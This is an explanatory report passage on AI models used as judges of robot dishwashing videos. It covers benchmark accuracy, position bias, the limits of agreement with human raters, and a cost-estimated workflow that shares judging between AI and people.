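In long recordings, the judge also has the problem of finding the relevant moment. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested 17 models, many of them much newer than those in the RoboReward tests. The models compared pairs of written answers to questions about video collections of roughly 100 hours each, and one answer in each pair described what was on screen more accurately. This task differs from judging robot clips, but it resembles searching two weeks of kitchen footage for the moment a glass got chipped.

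The best model, Gemini-3.7-Flash, chose correctly on 75.4% of 630 pairs. Many smaller models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, as did three models that other researchers had trained as judges, mostly on short clips. None of the models could watch 100 hours, so a search program gave them 128 frames, two from each of 64 half-minute chunks. The researchers examined 100 pairs that the strongest judges got wrong. The search had missed the deciding evidence in about 61% of these, and in another 15% it had found the right half-minute but picked the wrong frames. If a glass hits the tap for a quarter of a second, two frames from that half-minute will almost certainly miss it.

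People chose the intended answer 93.0% of the time on a sample of 152 pairs, but an AI model had already found the key moments for them, and the screen highlighted the differences between the answers. The gap between 75.4% and 93.0% therefore partly reflects the difficulty of searching. That difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, since the best of three models given only the two relevant segments, about an hour of video, still scored 73.6%.

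Even with this help, the human check took 87 hours. Three people judged each pair, which works out at about 11 minutes per answer.

### The same side every time

Some AI judges favour whichever option comes first. To measure this position bias, Islam and Song showed each pair of answers twice, swapping their positions the second time. A judge that responds only to the content should pick the opposite side after the swap.

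| AI judge | Picked the same side both times | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 14.8% | 67.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 21.6% | 65.2% | 13.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 37.3% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 49.1% | 35.1% | 15.7% |

Gemma got about 60% right in either order, but only 35% right in both orders. It picked the first option about 70% of the time, while people picked it 49.8% of the time. If a program always put the dishwashing robot's newest clip first, a judge like Gemma would make the robot seem to be improving even if it wasn't.

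Putting the clips in a random order stops the bias from favouring either one, but the judge still makes just as many mistakes. Asking twice is better, because the program can set aside pairs on which the verdict changes. Even when Gemini-3.7-Flash chose the same answer both times, it was wrong on 17% of the pairs.

### What agreement with people proves

An AI judge can agree with people on most pairs and still be almost useless on the difficult ones. In an invented example, 80% of the pairs show a racked plate and a smashed one, and the AI judge agrees with people on 98% of these. In the remaining pairs, both plates reach the rack and the judge has to choose the cleaner one. It agrees with people on 55% of these, barely better than guessing. Its overall agreement is 89%, but that would fall towards 55% as the robot stopped smashing plates. The automatic scorers in *BOT-Scale* had a similar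 weakness with successful attempts.

Lee and colleagues had a person check every example in their test set, but only after seeing the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting it. This probably made people more likely to accept doubtful scores. GPT-5 mini had also helped create many of the examples, and it came second out of the 22 models. On the part of the test where the scores originally came from people, it did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model it had beaten overall. The difference is small, but it is what one would expect if GPT-5 mini had an advantage on labels it helped produce.

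Human errors can also enter through the training recordings. RoboReward and Robometer both treat a demonstration as a complete success. If the person steering the arm left grease on a plate, the model learns that a greasy plate is a finished one. A model trained on people's comparisons can also learn to ignore what those people overlooked, such as where the gripper holds a glass. If a plate only looks clean on video, a person and the AI judge may agree that it is clean and both be wrong. Agreement therefore shows only that an AI judge can stand in for the people it was compared with, on the clips they judged.

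Public training videos may also not cover a particular kitchen's rules, such as keeping wine glasses apart in the rack. The simplest solution is to put these rules in the task description, which experienced dishwashers could write. Standards that are hard to put into words would need examples. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer further on 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, which raised its ranking score on such recordings from 0.44 to 0.80. The extra training needed only one graphics processor, but a single kitchen would take a long time to collect that many recordings.

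### Sharing the work

Wang and colleagues found that their AI judge generally became more accurate as the difference between the two images grew. This suggests letting the AI judge answer the easy pairs and people answer the doubtful ones. A kitchen could do it like this:

1. The AI judge sees every pair twice, with the clips swapped the second time.
2. If it picks the same clip both times, the program keeps the answer. Otherwise, the pair goes to a person.
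3. People also judge a random sample of the pairs the AI judge has answered, without seeing its answers.
4. If the sample shows that it is often wrong about something, such as glasses, people take over all pairs of that kind.

This example uses the 5,500 pairs from the workload formula, with one person spending 34 seconds on each. It assumes that people check a tenth of the answers the program keeps.

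| Pairs on which the AI judge is doubtful | Pairs that people judge | Human hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI judge | 5,500 | 52 | – |
| 20% | 1,540 | 15 | 37 |
| 50% | 3,025 | 29 | 23 |

The 20% is close to the rate at which Gemini-3.7-Flash changed its verdict in *PlaylistEval*, and the 50% is close to Gemma's rate. The real saving would probably be somewhat smaller, because people decide easy pairs faster than doubtful ones. People would also have spent some of the saved hours on easy pairs that teach the robot little.

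At the median dishwasher's wage, 37 hours of human judging would cost about $600. An AI judge costs money too. Islam and Song paid about 3.4 cents per pair for Gemini-3.7-Flash, so asking it about 5,500 pairs twice would cost about $374. Pairs of 15-second clips should cost less, since they need far fewer than the 128 frames Islam and Song used.

The robot studies report how well the robots learned, but not how many hours of human labelling the AI judges saved. Islam and Song compare costs for their own benchmark, where checking a pair cost about $0.50 when automated and about $4.70 when done by people. *RobotAPO* combined AI and human judges, using an AI model's ranking to choose which videos people reviewed first.

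In the 20% case, people check 440 of the answers that the program keeps. If 5% of these are wrong, the error rate for all the kept answers is probably between 3% and 7%. A sample of this size is large enough to catch a judge that is poor overall, but it may miss a problem with one kind of item. For example, if only one pair in fifty shows a wine glass, the sample will contain about nine such pairs. The kitchen should therefore check a larger share of the pairs in which a mistake would be expensive, even if the AI judge gives the same answer every time.
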